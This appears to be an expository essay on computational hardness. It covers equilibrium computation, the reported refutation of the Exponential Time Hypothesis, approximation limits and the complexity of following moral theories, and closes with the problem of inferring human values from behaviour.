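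In *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, Golowich (2026) shows that the 1/ε² in the exponent essentially cannot be improved when the error ε shrinks slowly as the game grows. Earlier proofs left open the possibility of replacing it with 1/ε. His proof, which an OpenAI model generated, assumes both ETH for PPAD and *PCP for PPAD*, the conjecture that finding equilibria stays hard even if a small fraction of players may behave badly. According to Deng and colleagues, an OpenAI preprint reports a proof of PCP for PPAD. If that proof is right, the bound needs only ETH for PPAD.

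Deng and colleagues show that equilibria can be hard to find even when larger errors are allowed. Under ETH for PPAD, for every fixed ε below 1, even 0.99, there is a number of players for which finding an ε-approximate equilibrium takes quasipolynomial time. At ε = 1, any strategies form an equilibrium, because nobody can gain more than the whole range of payoffs by switching. The number of players must rise as ε approaches 1, and for any given number, a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve some error below 1.

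Many of these hardness proofs start from a problem about *generalised circuits*, and the exact error tolerance at which that problem becomes easy is now known. A generalised circuit is a network of simple arithmetic and logical gates that can feed back into one another, and the task is to find values between 0 and 1 that satisfy every gate to within ε. Early proofs showed hardness only for such tiny values of ε that an error of 0.001 might still have been easy to achieve. Partly to address this, Deligkas and colleagues showed that the problem is PPAD-hard for any ε below 0.1. In *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits*, Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (2026) prove that it is PPAD-complete for every fixed ε below 1/6 and solvable in polynomial time from 1/6 upwards.

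One obstacle is the number of payoffs that must be looked up. If 30 people each choose between two actions, a table needs a payoff for every person in each of 2^30 combinations, or about 32 billion numbers. Rubinstein proved that finding an approximate equilibrium among n players can require looking up a number of payoffs that grows exponentially with n, even for a fixed error. This result doesn't depend on any conjecture, and a faster computer wouldn't reduce the number of lookups.

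### Help from a traffic light

Equilibria are easier to find if the players can follow a shared signal. Suppose two drivers meet at a narrow crossing, with these payoffs for the first driver and the second:

| | Second waits | Second goes |
|---|---|---|
| First waits | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| First goes | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In one Nash equilibrium, each driver independently waits with probability 2/3. They sometimes collide, and each gets about 4.67 on average. Suppose instead that a traffic light shows both drivers red half the time, only the first driver green a quarter of the time, and only the second driver green the remaining quarter. A driver who sees green knows that the other is waiting, and gets 7 from going, compared with 6 from waiting. A driver who sees red knows there is a 2/3 chance that the other is also waiting. Waiting and going are then both worth 14/3 on average, so neither driver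 can gain by disobeying the light. This is a *correlated equilibrium*, a concept the economist Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, and it gives each driver 5.25 on average.

*Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (Cheval, Horn and colleagues, 2026) notes that linear programming finds a correlated equilibrium in polynomial time for games given by payoff tables. The unknowns are the probabilities of each combination of instructions, and the requirement that nobody gains by disobeying is a set of inequalities on weighted sums of them. In a Nash equilibrium the players randomise independently, so the probability of a combination is a product of unknowns, which a linear program can't include. Two players with 100 actions each produce 10,000 unknowns and 19,800 inequalities about disobedience, which an ordinary computer can handle. The same program can also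 find the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff, which at this crossing is the traffic light, with 5.25 for each player.

This advantage shrinks in games that unfold over several moves. A player with 20 decision points and two options at each has 2^20 complete plans, or about a million, even if the tree of moves is small. Suppose a mediator privately recommends a complete plan to each player before play begins. Cheval and colleagues prove that finding some correlated equilibrium of this kind is in PPAD for any number of players, as long as no player forgets what they have seen or done. They haven't shown that the problem is PPAD-hard in general, but it is for two players if the solution may mix only a limited number of combinations of plans. If the mediator instead reveals the advice one decision at a time, a polynomial-time algorithm finds an equilibrium.

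Finding a good equilibrium can be much harder than finding any equilibrium. With complete plans, one version of the problem is to decide whether some correlated equilibrium gives the players a total payoff above a set level. Cheval and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Horn that this is at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time.

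## What a hardness result says about the problem actually faced

The NP-hardness of the travelling salesman problem is a fact about the class of all possible lists of stops, but a delivery firm needs a route only for tomorrow's list. The theorem makes finding that route hard in practice only if P and NP differ, tomorrow's list is one of the difficult ones, the list is long enough for growth rates to matter, and the firm needs the shortest route. Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

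### How much each result assumes

Some hardness results need no unproved assumption. The *time hierarchy theorem*, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, shows that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. One proof uses a program D that reads the text of another program, runs that program with the same text as input for up to 2^n steps, where n is the length of the text, and gives the opposite answer. If some polynomial-time program always gave the same answers as D, we could pad its text with blank lines until 2^n steps were enough for it to finish. D would then give the opposite answer on that text. So no polynomial-time program can solve the problem that D solves in exponential time.

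In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein extended chess to boards of n by n squares with more pieces, and showed that positions on these boards can encode any exponential-time computation. So no polynomial-time algorithm can decide who wins from every position, whether or not P equals NP. But their proof relies on games that last exponentially many moves. In ordinary chess, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. If the larger boards have a similar limit that grows only polynomially with n, a program can search the whole game using polynomial memory, and the unconditional proof no longer applies.

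| Assumption | Status in December 2026 | A result that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | n × n chess has no polynomial-time algorithm |
| P ≠ PSPACE | Open | Planning with certain effects and states described by facts has none |
| P ≠ NP | Open | The travelling salesman problem has none |
| Satisfiability Hypothesis | Open | Tours of n points in the plane can't always be found in 2^(n^0.49) steps |
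| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Refuted | 3-SAT with n variables needs 2^(cn) steps for some c above 0 |

Each assumption in the table implies the ones above it, so refuting one leaves the results higher up untouched.

Nobody has an unconditional proof that 3-SAT is hard. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) describes such proofs as far beyond current techniques for general models of computation, and studies weaker models instead. A result of November 2026 is also about a restricted model, which allows only additions and multiplications. It concerns the *permanent* of a table of numbers, which has the same formula as the determinant but with every minus sign changed to a plus. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports on the proof, found by an Anthropic model, that calculating the permanent this way takes more than polynomially many operations.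 The proof doesn't settle P versus NP.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis never meant that a computer has to try every combination. A 3-SAT formula with 100 variables has about 10^30 combinations of truth values, but the best earlier methods needed roughly 1.31^100 steps, or about 500 billion. The hypothesis was that nobody can push the base of this power arbitrarily close to 1. The algorithms of October 2026 do exactly that. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give their running time as:

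2^(O(n log log n/√log n)).

If we ignore the constant hidden by the O, the exponent is n divided by √(log n)/log log n. This divisor grows without limit, so the running time eventually drops below 2^(cn) for every c > 0. But the divisor is only about 1.5 when n is 2^100, and about 7.5 when n is 2^10,000.

The saving applies to much more than 3-SAT. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) shows that if a machine can check a proposed solution in t steps, another machine can determine whether a solution exists in 2^(O(t log log t/√log t)) steps.

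Brunner and colleagues propose returning to the *Satisfiability Hypothesis*, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. For 3-SAT, it rules out a running time of 2^(n^c) for every fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. The exponent n^0.99 is n divided by n^0.01, and that divisor grows from 2 when n is 2^100 to 2^100 when n is 2^10,000. The new algorithms save far less than this, so they don't contradict the older hypothesis.

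Many lower bounds that relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis still hold in a slightly weaker form under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, because they work by translating 3-SAT into another problem. One such problem is deciding whether a round trip can visit every junction exactly once on a map where roads meet only at junctions. A formula with s variables and clauses in total becomes a map with about s² junctions. If an algorithm could handle N junctions in 2^(N^0.4) steps, it would solve the formula in about 2^(s^0.8) steps, which the Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out. That hypothesis also rules out exponents of N^0.49 and N^0.499 but allows √N/log N, while the Exponential Time Hypothesis rules out any exponent that grows more slowly than √N, a difference that doesn't matter to someone planning a trip.

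*Approximating the best Nash Equilibrium* (Braverman, Ko and Weinstein, 2014) studies the search for an approximate equilibrium that is also good for the players as a group. It builds on a technique in which two players each give truth values for a random batch of about √n parts of a formula with n variables. With 10,000 variables and batches of 100, two batches share one variable on average, so players who give inconsistent answers are often caught. A batch has about 2^√n possible answers, so the game has roughly N = 2^√n actions. An algorithm that found such an equilibrium in time polynomial in N would therefore solve the formula in about 2^√n steps, apart from logarithmic factors in the exponent.

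The Satisfiability Hypothesis rules that out too, so a polynomial-time algorithm for these equilibria remains unlikely. It also rules out an algorithm that takes N^((log N)^0.9) steps, because this equals 2^(n^0.95). But it doesn't rule out one that takes N^(log N/log log N) steps, which the Exponential Time Hypothesis did rule out.

Some bounds have been overturned. *Cluster Editing* asks whether adding or removing at most k links can turn a network into separate groups whose members are all linked to each other. The best known method took about 1.62^k steps, apart from a polynomial term. Cao and Chen conjectured that the dependence on k could be less than exponential, but others soon refuted this by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (Firbas and Sorge, 2026) has now proved the conjecture, so anyone who cited the refutation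 without its assumption made a false claim about Cluster Editing.

### Hard classes with easy instances

Even if P and NP differ, an NP-hard class can contain huge instances that are easy. Chip designers use satisfiability formulas to check whether a circuit can produce a wrong output, and solvers can often handle formulas with millions of variables. A typical solver guesses the value of a variable and follows the consequences. When it reaches a contradiction, it identifies the guesses responsible and adds a condition forbidding that combination, so one contradiction can rule out an enormous number of assignments. João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced this approach in 1996. It works well when contradictions have few causes, as they often do in circuits built from separate parts.

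The same kind of solver can fail on a tiny formula. The claim that 21 pigeons can fit into 20 holes, with no more than one in each, can be written as a formula with 420 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. Counting is enough to show that the claim is false. But Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the form of reasoning behind these solvers needs exponentially many steps to refute such claims as the number of pigeons grows. The number of variables is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, and an instance that is too hard for one method may be trivial for another.

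*Average-case* analysis is the study of how long an algorithm takes on instances drawn from a stated probability distribution. For 3-SAT, the obvious choice is to pick the clauses at random. A large random formula almost certainly has a solution if it has well under 4.27 clauses per variable, and almost certainly has none if it has well over 4.27. Most of the formulas that take solvers longest are near that ratio. These findings don't carry over to formulas that encode circuits, because they look nothing like random ones.

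Some problems also seem to be hard on average. Suppose coin tosses decide who knows whom among a million people, and then someone secretly picks a group and introduces all its members to each other. Known fast methods can find the group only if it has around a thousand members or more, although a much smaller one would already be larger than any group of mutual acquaintances that arises by chance. Elad Hazan and Robert Krauthgamer, cited by Braverman and colleagues, showed that finding a good approximate equilibrium is at least as hard as finding a hidden group whose size is on the order of log n, where n is the number of people.

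Smoothed analysis lies between worst-case and average-case analysis. Victor Klee and George Minty showed in 1972 that the simplex method can visit all 2^n corners of a slightly deformed n-dimensional cube, but people who use it on real problems rarely see anything like this. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained why in 2001. They let an adversary choose the worst possible linear program, then added a small random error to each number. The errors destroy the exact coincidences that the bad cases depend on, so a version of the simplex method takes, on average, a number of steps that is polynomial in the size of the program and in one divided by the size of the errors.

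This is reassuring when the numbers are measurements, such as travel times. It doesn't help with the pigeons, because their formula contains no measurements to disturb. Noise also doesn't make exact equilibria easy to find, unless every PPAD problem has a fast randomised algorithm.

*Parameterised* analysis looks for a feature of the instance that accounts for its difficulty. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, illustrates it with two NP-hard problems, Vertex Cover and Clique. For Vertex Cover, suppose a museum with 10,000 junctions has 20 guards and wants one at at least one end of every corridor. There are about 4 × 10^61 ways to place them. But the museum can pick any unguarded corridor and consider only two options, a guard at one end or the other. Repeating this until the guards run out gives at most 2^20 combinations, or about a million. With k guards, the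 number of steps is 2^k times a polynomial in the size of the museum, so the problem stays manageable for a big museum if k is small.

The Clique problem is to decide whether a network of n people contains k who all know each other. Checking every group of k takes about n^k steps. Most researchers believe that no algorithm can solve the problem in f(k) · n^c steps, where f depends only on k and c is a constant. Molter compares the role of this hypothesis, known as FPT ≠ W[1], to that of P ≠ NP.

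The corresponding parameter for a Bayesian network is its *treewidth*, which is low when the links nearly form a tree. If a doctor's network has 50 yes-or-no facts and a treewidth of 4, exact calculation takes on the order of 50 × 2^5 = 1,600 steps, even though there are 2^50 combinations of facts. The hardness theorem covers this network, but a theorem about networks of low treewidth is more informative about it.

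### Problems of a fixed size

The running times so far describe how work grows with the size of the instance, so they don't apply to a single instance. In ordinary chess, perfect play from the starting position leads to a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. If three one-line programs each print a different one of these results, one of them gives the right answer immediately, although nobody knows which. A table could cover every other position on the 8 × 8 board. It would have more than 10^44 entries, far too many to store, but its size is fixed, so ordinary chess has no asymptotic complexity. The theorem about n × n boards therefore doesn't imply that ordinary chess is unsolvable.

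J. M. Robson proved in 1984 that n × n checkers, like n × n chess, has no polynomial-time algorithm. But in 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues announced that ordinary checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly. Their computation had begun in 1989. The game has about 5 × 10^20 positions, but they needed to examine only around 10^14 of them for the proof, because a player who follows a good strategy never reaches most of the rest.

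Someone has to find the answer before the one-line program can be written to print it, and for checkers that took 18 years. The program's existence therefore doesn't make an instance easy to solve. It shows only that the difficulty of a single instance has to be established by something other than a theorem about how the required computation grows with problem size.

Researchers occasionally prove a hardness bound for inputs of a fixed size. Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer considered sentences of at most 610 characters in a particular logical language about whole numbers and finite sets of them. They proved that any circuit that correctly decides which of these sentences are true needs at least 10^125 gates, too many to fit in the known universe. So even a finite problem can be infeasible to solve. But the theorem is about the whole class of sentences, many of which are easy to decide.

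Asymptotic results can also exaggerate progress. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) estimates how large a formula must be before Anthropic's algorithm beats the best earlier ones. When there are as many clauses as variables, the improved estimate for counting solutions is about 2^420 clauses. For 3-SAT in general, no algorithm that uses the same kind of recursion can beat the earlier ones below about 2^6000 variables. For comparison, the observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms. Majdoddin estimates that OpenAI's algorithm overtakes the earlier methods only at even larger sizes. Firbas and Sorge likewise say that their method for Cluster Editing isn't competitive at practical sizes.

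The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis hasn't made it easier to solve any formula a person could write down. Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, told AFP that he expects almost no one to be affected immediately (The Standard, 2026). He added that improvements usually follow a first breakthrough.

### When a near miss is easy and when it isn't

The delivery firm would probably accept a route one per cent longer than the shortest. In the 1990s, Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell independently showed that a polynomial-time algorithm can find such a route, or one within any other fixed percentage of the shortest, if the stops are points in the plane and distances are measured in straight lines. Finding the shortest route is NP-hard even in this case, so almost all the difficulty comes from requiring the exact shortest route instead of accepting one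 that is slightly longer.

With arbitrary prices instead of distances, approximating the cheapest tour is as hard as finding it. Suppose there are 100 towns, and travel between two towns costs 1 if a direct road joins them and 1,000,000 if not. If a tour of all 100 towns can use only direct roads, the cheapest tour costs 100. Otherwise it costs at least 1,000,099. An algorithm that always came within a factor of 1,000 of the cheapest tour would find one costing at most 100,000 in the first case, so its result would show whether a tour using only direct roads exists. Deciding whether such a tour exists is NP-hard, and raising the price of travel where there is no direct road extends the argument to larger factors.

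Most problems lie between these extremes. If the museum doesn't know how many guards it needs, it can pick an unguarded corridor, put guards at both ends, and repeat until every corridor is guarded. No two of the chosen corridors share an end, so any solution needs a separate guard for each of them, and this method uses at most twice the minimum. In *Max-Cut*, the goal is to split a network into two sides so that as many links as possible run between them. Michel Goemans and David Williamson published a method in 1995 that always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum.

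For years, nobody knew whether a fast algorithm could guarantee better than 87.8% for Max-Cut or a factor of 2 for the guards. *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026) gives the best limits that researchers had derived directly from P ≠ NP, which ruled out only guarantees above 16/17 (about 94.1%) for Max-Cut and below √2 (about 1.41) times the minimum for the guards.

The *Unique Games Conjecture*, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, closes both gaps. It concerns equations that each fix the difference between two unknowns, with numbers that wrap around as on a clock with p hours. If all the equations can hold at once, solving them is easy, because choosing a value for one unknown determines every unknown linked to it. If only 99% can hold, using a false equation gives wrong values for the unknowns that follow. According to *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* (Aaronson 2026),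 the conjecture is that in this second case, for a large enough p, it is NP-hard to satisfy even 1% of the equations.

A proof that OpenAI released in October 2026 implies that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than about 87.8% for Max-Cut or a fixed factor below 2 for the guards. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, quoted by Aaronson, says that OpenAI also directly proved the best possible limits for Max-Cut and the whole family of constraint problems. The aim in these problems is to satisfy as many requirements as possible, such as wedding guests' seating preferences, an example from *New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018). Semidefinite programming, a standard technique, gives the best guarantee that any fast algorithm can offer for all of them.

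Experts disagreed about these conjectures. Some researchers expected the Unique Games Conjecture to be refuted eventually, until partial results shifted opinion in 2018, but it turned out to be true. Hundreds of papers relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, although Ryan Williams publicly doubted it, and it turned out to be false. This is a reason to be careful with results that rest on unproved conjectures. P ≠ NP is a safer assumption than most, because refuting it would take a vastly larger speedup than the one found in October.

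An approximation guarantee is also a worst-case result. Max-Cut algorithms usually do better than 87.8% on ordinary networks, and the theorem rules out neither this nor slower methods that get closer to the optimum. However, extra time can only help so much. If the Satisfiability Hypothesis is true, there is a fixed fraction below 1 such that no algorithm can reliably distinguish 3-SAT formulas that can be fully satisfied from those in which at most that fraction of the conditions can be satisfied together, even in 2^(m^0.99) steps, where m is the number of conditions (Brunner et al.).

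### One instance, many classes

The formula "(x or y) and (not y or z)" belongs to many classes of problems. It is an instance of general satisfiability, which is NP-complete. It is also an instance of 2-SAT, in which each condition mentions at most two variables, and which an algorithm can solve in time proportional to the formula's length. It is also the only member of a third class, which a one-line program solves. Complexity is a property of classes, so the formula has no true complexity of its own. The no-free-lunch theorems also depend on the class, since whether all methods tie depends on which other functions are in the set.

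The argument "my decision is an instance of an NP-hard problem, so I can't work out the best action" doesn't establish its conclusion, because every easy instance of an NP-hard problem also satisfies the premise. We would also need to know that no easier class contains the decision, or at least that nobody can recognise such a class.

In 1994, Pekka Orponen, Ker-I Ko, Uwe Schöning and Osamu Watanabe published a measure of how difficult a single instance is. The *instance complexity* of an instance is the length of the shortest program that solves it within a time limit and never gives a wrong answer on any other instance, though it may answer "don't know" there. This measure still depends on a class of instances, because the program has to avoid errors on all of them. It also has an upper limit, because a program can always store the instance together with its answer.

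### New instances, opponents and unknown odds

Storing answers works for a finite list of problems, but an environment may keep producing new ones. Suppose a class of problems has no polynomial-time algorithm. Then any polynomial-time program that answers "don't know" when it can't solve an instance, and is otherwise always right, must fail on infinitely many instances. If it failed on only finitely many, adding a table of the missing answers would give a polynomial-time algorithm for the whole class. So an agent that has to deal with everything in a hard class can't cover all its program's failures by memorizing answers. This is the best reason to take hardness theorems seriously even though they don't apply to single instances. How much it matters depends on how often the environment produces instances on which the agent's program fails, and the theorem gives no information about that.

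Opponents can make the worst case happen often. Web servers commonly store items in a *hash table*, which uses a formula to spread them across many slots so that finding one takes only a few steps on average. In 2003, Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach showed that an attacker who knows the formula can send items that all land in the same slot. The server then has to compare each new item with all the earlier ones, so 100,000 items require about 5 billion comparisons. The usual defence is to choose the formula at random and keep it secret, so that attackers can't work out in advance which items will share a slot.

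In 2005, Dan Gutfreund, Ronen Shaltiel and Amnon Ta-Shma described a much more general attack, which works on any fast program for satisfiability if P and NP differ. The attacker writes a formula F that expresses the claim "this program wrongly rejects some satisfiable formula of length n", and runs the program on F. If the claim is true and the program rejects F, then it has wrongly rejected F itself. If the program accepts F, the attacker uses the program to fill in F's variables one at a time. This produces either a satisfiable formula that the program wrongly rejects or a contradiction in the program's answers. For infinitely many lengths, the attacker ends up with a short list of formulas that includes at least one the program gets wrong. The attack takes polynomial time, but longer than the program it attacks.

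An opponent with less computing power than the agent may be unable to find problems that the agent can't solve. In 1995, Impagliazzo described a possible world, Heuristica, where P and NP differ but finding a hard instance takes about as long as solving it. Nobody has ruled out that we live in that world. Cryptographers assume we don't, because they need a quick way to produce problems that are hard for everyone else.

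Even without an opponent, the agent might not know which distribution its problems come from. If it averages over the possibilities using Solomonoff's prior, an algorithm's average running time on instances of a given size is within a constant factor of its worst-case running time, as Ming Li and Paul Vitányi proved in 1992. As with search under the same prior, a short program can find the worst instance, which therefore keeps a fixed, though perhaps tiny, share of the weight. So a general preference for simplicity isn't enough to justify ignoring the worst case.

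The delivery firm has better evidence than that. If its software has found a good enough route within a minute on each of the last 1,000 days, and if each day's stops are an independent draw from an unchanging distribution, the firm can be 95% confident that the software will fail on fewer than 0.3% of days. No hardness theorem conflicts with this estimate, but it would stop being reliable if the firm expanded into a new city or if a competitor could choose the stops.

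## How hard it is to follow a moral theory or to learn people's values

A moral theory such as utilitarianism has a computational complexity only once someone states which class of problems it has to solve. Stenseke defines such problems for three families of moral theory and finds that most of the problems are intractable in the worst case. The analysis mostly assumes the agent already knows what is valuable or what the rules are. An agent that has to learn these things from people faces further limits, some of which would remain even with unlimited computing power.

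### Turning a theory into a problem

Stenseke considers three ways to treat a moral theory as a computational problem. The broadest treats it as a general algorithm for the task "do what is moral", a task too vague for complexity theory to apply. A narrower approach treats a theory as a strategy for a particular dilemma, such as whether to kill one person to save five. We could then compare how quickly two theories reach an answer, but we would need a further theory to judge which answer is better. The description of the dilemma can also favour one theory. If it lists obligations but not outcomes, a theory that judges actions by their outcomes can't be applied.

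The narrowest approach, which Stenseke adopts, is to study a specific problem stated in the theory's own terms. For a utilitarian, the input might be a list of acts with a number for how good each outcome is, and the output is the act with the highest number. This makes the inputs and outputs exact. The broader tasks also depend on this narrow one, because an agent that can't apply utilitarianism to particular cases can't apply it in general. But the hardness of the narrow task carries over to the broad one only if the broad task includes all the hard instances, and everyday life may not include them all.

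### From one act to a plan

In the simplest problem, the agent has n possible acts, and an oracle gives the value of each outcome in one step. The agent goes through the list once and remembers the best act so far, which takes at most 5n + 3 steps. (The procedure as printed starts with a best value of 0, so it picks no act when every outcome is bad. Starting with the first act's value fixes this.) If each outcome has several values that add up, such as pleasure, fairness and trust, the time is proportional to the number of acts times the number of values. Known risks don't add much time either. Maximising expected value takes about as long as choosing the act with the best worst case, although the two rules can lead to different acts.

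The work grows much faster when the agent can combine acts. Suppose that after a flood, a relief team can open a shelter, deliver food, repair a bridge and broadcast a warning, each at most once. The value of a plan may differ from the sum of the values of its acts, because food deliveries might achieve little until the bridge is repaired.

| Possible acts | Plans of one or two acts, ignoring order | Plans of any length, ignoring order | Plans of any length, if order matters |
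|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 55 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 210 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10^18 |

If order matters, four acts can be combined into 64 plans: 4 of one act, 12 of two, 24 of three and 24 of four. A team could evaluate all of them in an afternoon, and Stenseke agrees that small cases like this aren't a practical concern. With 20 acts, there are far too many orders to check them all.

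As with the salads, this growth comes from letting every combination have any value. A team that has evaluated 14 of the 15 unordered plans still can't rule out that the last one is the best. The task is the same as the black-box search in the no-free-lunch theorems, with plans as the inputs, so no algorithm can avoid the evaluations, even if P equals NP. The growth also depends on how the agent gets the values. If it received all 2^n − 1 values in a table, it could find the highest in one pass, in time proportional to the length of the table.

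If the total value is the sum of each action's separate value, four evaluations are enough. Suppose the shelter is worth 8, the food 5, the bridge −2 because of its cost, and the warning 3. The team should do everything except repair the bridge, for a total of 16. If repairing the bridge also makes the food deliveries worth 6 more, the team needs only one additional number to see that doing all four is worth 20.

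Interactions between pairs of acts are enough to make the general problem NP-hard, because they can encode Max-Cut, the problem of splitting a network into two groups with as many links between them as possible. In this encoding, each act is choosing a person, which is worth the number of links that person has, and 2 is subtracted whenever two linked people are both chosen. The value of a chosen group is then the number of links between it and everyone else. If every interaction is positive, so that acts only help each other, a polynomial-time algorithm finds the best plan. The difficulty therefore depends on whether good acts interfere with each other and how complex the pattern of interference is.

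### Rules that are quick to apply

Following a rule seems easier than calculating consequences. In 2020, Felix Lindner and colleagues compared how hard it is to decide whether a given plan is morally permissible under different principles. The decision takes linear time under a theory that judges the acts themselves. Under principles about avoiding harm, it is as hard as showing that a list of logical conditions can't all be met. Under utilitarianism, it is PSPACE-complete, as is planning when states are described by facts.

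Carson Reynolds made an early complexity analysis of ethical acts in 2005, and Miles Brundage informally discussed the computational limits of moral machines in 2014. Stenseke lists Brundage among those who think rule-based ethics is computationally simpler than its rivals, and replies that in many cases this is false. A rule of the form "in situation X, do Y" takes only one step to apply if the agent can look up the answer. But a complete table for situations described by 40 yes-or-no facts has about a trillion entries, and someone has to work out the right act for each. The agent also has to recognise when it is in situation X. For a self-driving car, "Do not harm others" mostly means avoiding collisions, while a classroom robot could harm a child in many ways that it wouldn't recognise as harm. Human laws have the same problem, and much of their meaning in new cases is decided by courts.

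The golden rule, "treat others as you would like others to treat you", can take little computation to follow but a great deal of knowledge. An agent that consults only its own preferences has to check each act against each preference. This is quick but leads to bad decisions, since a judge who wouldn't want to go to prison could never send anyone there. If the agent considers how its acts affect everyone's preferences, two acts, five preferences per person and 8 billion people require 80 billion checks. A computer that makes a billion checks per second would finish in 80 seconds, but finding out what 8 billion people prefer is much harder.

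Some researchers write moral rules in formal logic so that a machine can reason about them. Several of these systems extend *modal logic*, the logic of necessity and possibility. Checking whether a statement is true in one fully described situation takes linear time, but for several standard systems, checking whether it is true in every possible situation is PSPACE-complete. One logic about what agents bring about is undecidable. In 2013, Guido Governatori and colleagues presented a tractable logic of obligations and permissions, but it can express only fairly simple statements. The hardness results matter most for proving that a set of rules will never conflict. Checking whether one act breaks one rule is usually easier if the agent knows the facts.

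### Rules that depend on other people

A machine that always cooperates doesn't have to calculate anything about the people it deals with, but one that tries to predict them might need to model what they believe about it, what they think it believes about them, and so on. With four models of other agents at each of four levels of nesting, it has to solve 4^4 = 256 planning problems with hidden states, each from a class that is PSPACE-complete.

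Stenseke also asks how hard it is to find strategies that would be good for everyone if everyone followed them. Finding the Nash equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard, and so is getting close to that total. Correlated equilibria, like the one with the traffic light, are easier to find. But when a game has many players and is described compactly instead of with a full payoff table, finding the best correlated equilibrium is usually NP-hard too. These results matter more to someone designing rules for a society than to a single person, who would gain little from following the best equilibrium if others didn't.

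Limits on computation sometimes make good behaviour easier. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. If they know they will play exactly 100 times, they have no reason to cooperate in the last round, so they have none in the 99th, and so on back to the first. In 1985, Abraham Neyman showed that cooperation can be an equilibrium if the players' memories are too small to count the rounds.

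### Learning a virtue from examples

Virtue ethics focuses on character traits, such as courage and fairness, and on the practical wisdom that comes from experience. Stenseke thinks a full analysis of virtue ethics would require a computational description of a human being, and so examines only the ability to learn. Suppose a learner sees descriptions of acts that people have labelled as courageous or not, and has to label new ones. By the no-free-lunch theorem, no learner succeeds for every possible way of labelling the acts.

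Learning can be cheap if the learner starts with a suitable list of candidate rules. Leslie Valiant introduced a model of this in 1984. If one of N rules is exactly right and the learner picks any rule that fits all its examples, the number of examples it needs is at most about:

(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Here ε is the error rate the learner can tolerate on new cases and δ is the chance of exceeding it. If both are 5%, 337 examples are enough to choose among a million rules and 613 among a trillion. As with empirical risk minimisation, the examples must be independent draws from one unchanging distribution, and finding a rule that fits them all may be NP-hard. The labels must also be right. If people usually mistake recklessness for courage, the learner will learn the same mistake.

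### How much depends on perfection

Stenseke concludes from these results that perfect moral machines are impossible. "Perfect" is a very demanding standard here, because the machine has to find the exact optimum on every instance of each class, and for most of the results it has to do so in polynomial time. Those results also depend on P and NP being different, or on a similar assumption. A machine that handles every case it actually meets still isn't perfect if it would fail on others.

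Stenseke gives two main reasons for requiring the exact optimum: the theories themselves prescribe it, and anyone who accepts less has to say how much less is acceptable, since an approximation might achieve only half as much as the best act. Stenseke argues that theories that permit suboptimal acts face the same question, because they too need a threshold. The question is fair, but being unable to name the right threshold doesn't make every shortfall equally bad. A relief team that can prove its plan achieves 99% of the possible benefit is in a much better position than one that can't prove anything.

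Approximation makes some of these problems easier, but not others. The fast approximation method for Max-Cut also works for the Max-Cut version of the planning problem. But if plans can have arbitrary values, there might be only one plan with any value, and finding a plan with any value is then as hard as finding the best one. Approximation is also hard for problems like choosing which children to attend to in a kindergarten with more children than babysitters, where the children's moods change even while nobody is watching them. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that for problems of this kind, it is PSPACE-hard even to tell whether the best possible reward is above zero, which rules out any fast method that guarantees a fixed share of that reward. Guarantees become possible if the limit on how many children get attention only has to hold on average.

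The impossibility result therefore depends on requiring success on every instance, but not entirely on requiring exactness. It applies to people as much as to machines. Stenseke expects AI to do better than people on a range of tasks related to ethical decisions.

### Inferring values from behaviour

An agent could try to learn what people value by watching what they choose. But people make mistakes, so the agent has to work out both what they want and how they go wrong. For example, someone who always buys cake and never salad may prefer cake, or may want to eat salad but give in to temptation.

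| What the person values | How the person chooses | What the person buys | What a helper should bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | Always picks the best option | Cake | Cake |
| Salad | Always picks the worst option | Cake | Salad |
| Neither | Buys cake out of habit | Cake | Either |

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that this problem arises for any behaviour and any set of values, because some way of choosing always turns those values into that behaviour. That way of choosing can ignore the values and simply produce the behaviour. The explanations in the table can agree about what the person would do in every possible situation, so further observation can't tell them apart. Asking the person doesn't settle it either, because the answer is more behaviour to interpret.

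Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't single out the right one. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces the behaviour is K bits long. An explanation pairs a set of values with a way of choosing, and running the pair reproduces the behaviour, so no pair can be much shorter than K bits. But adding a few instructions to the K-bit program gives a pair in which the person values doing exactly what the program does and chooses perfectly. This absurd explanation, in which the person never makes a mistake, is therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.

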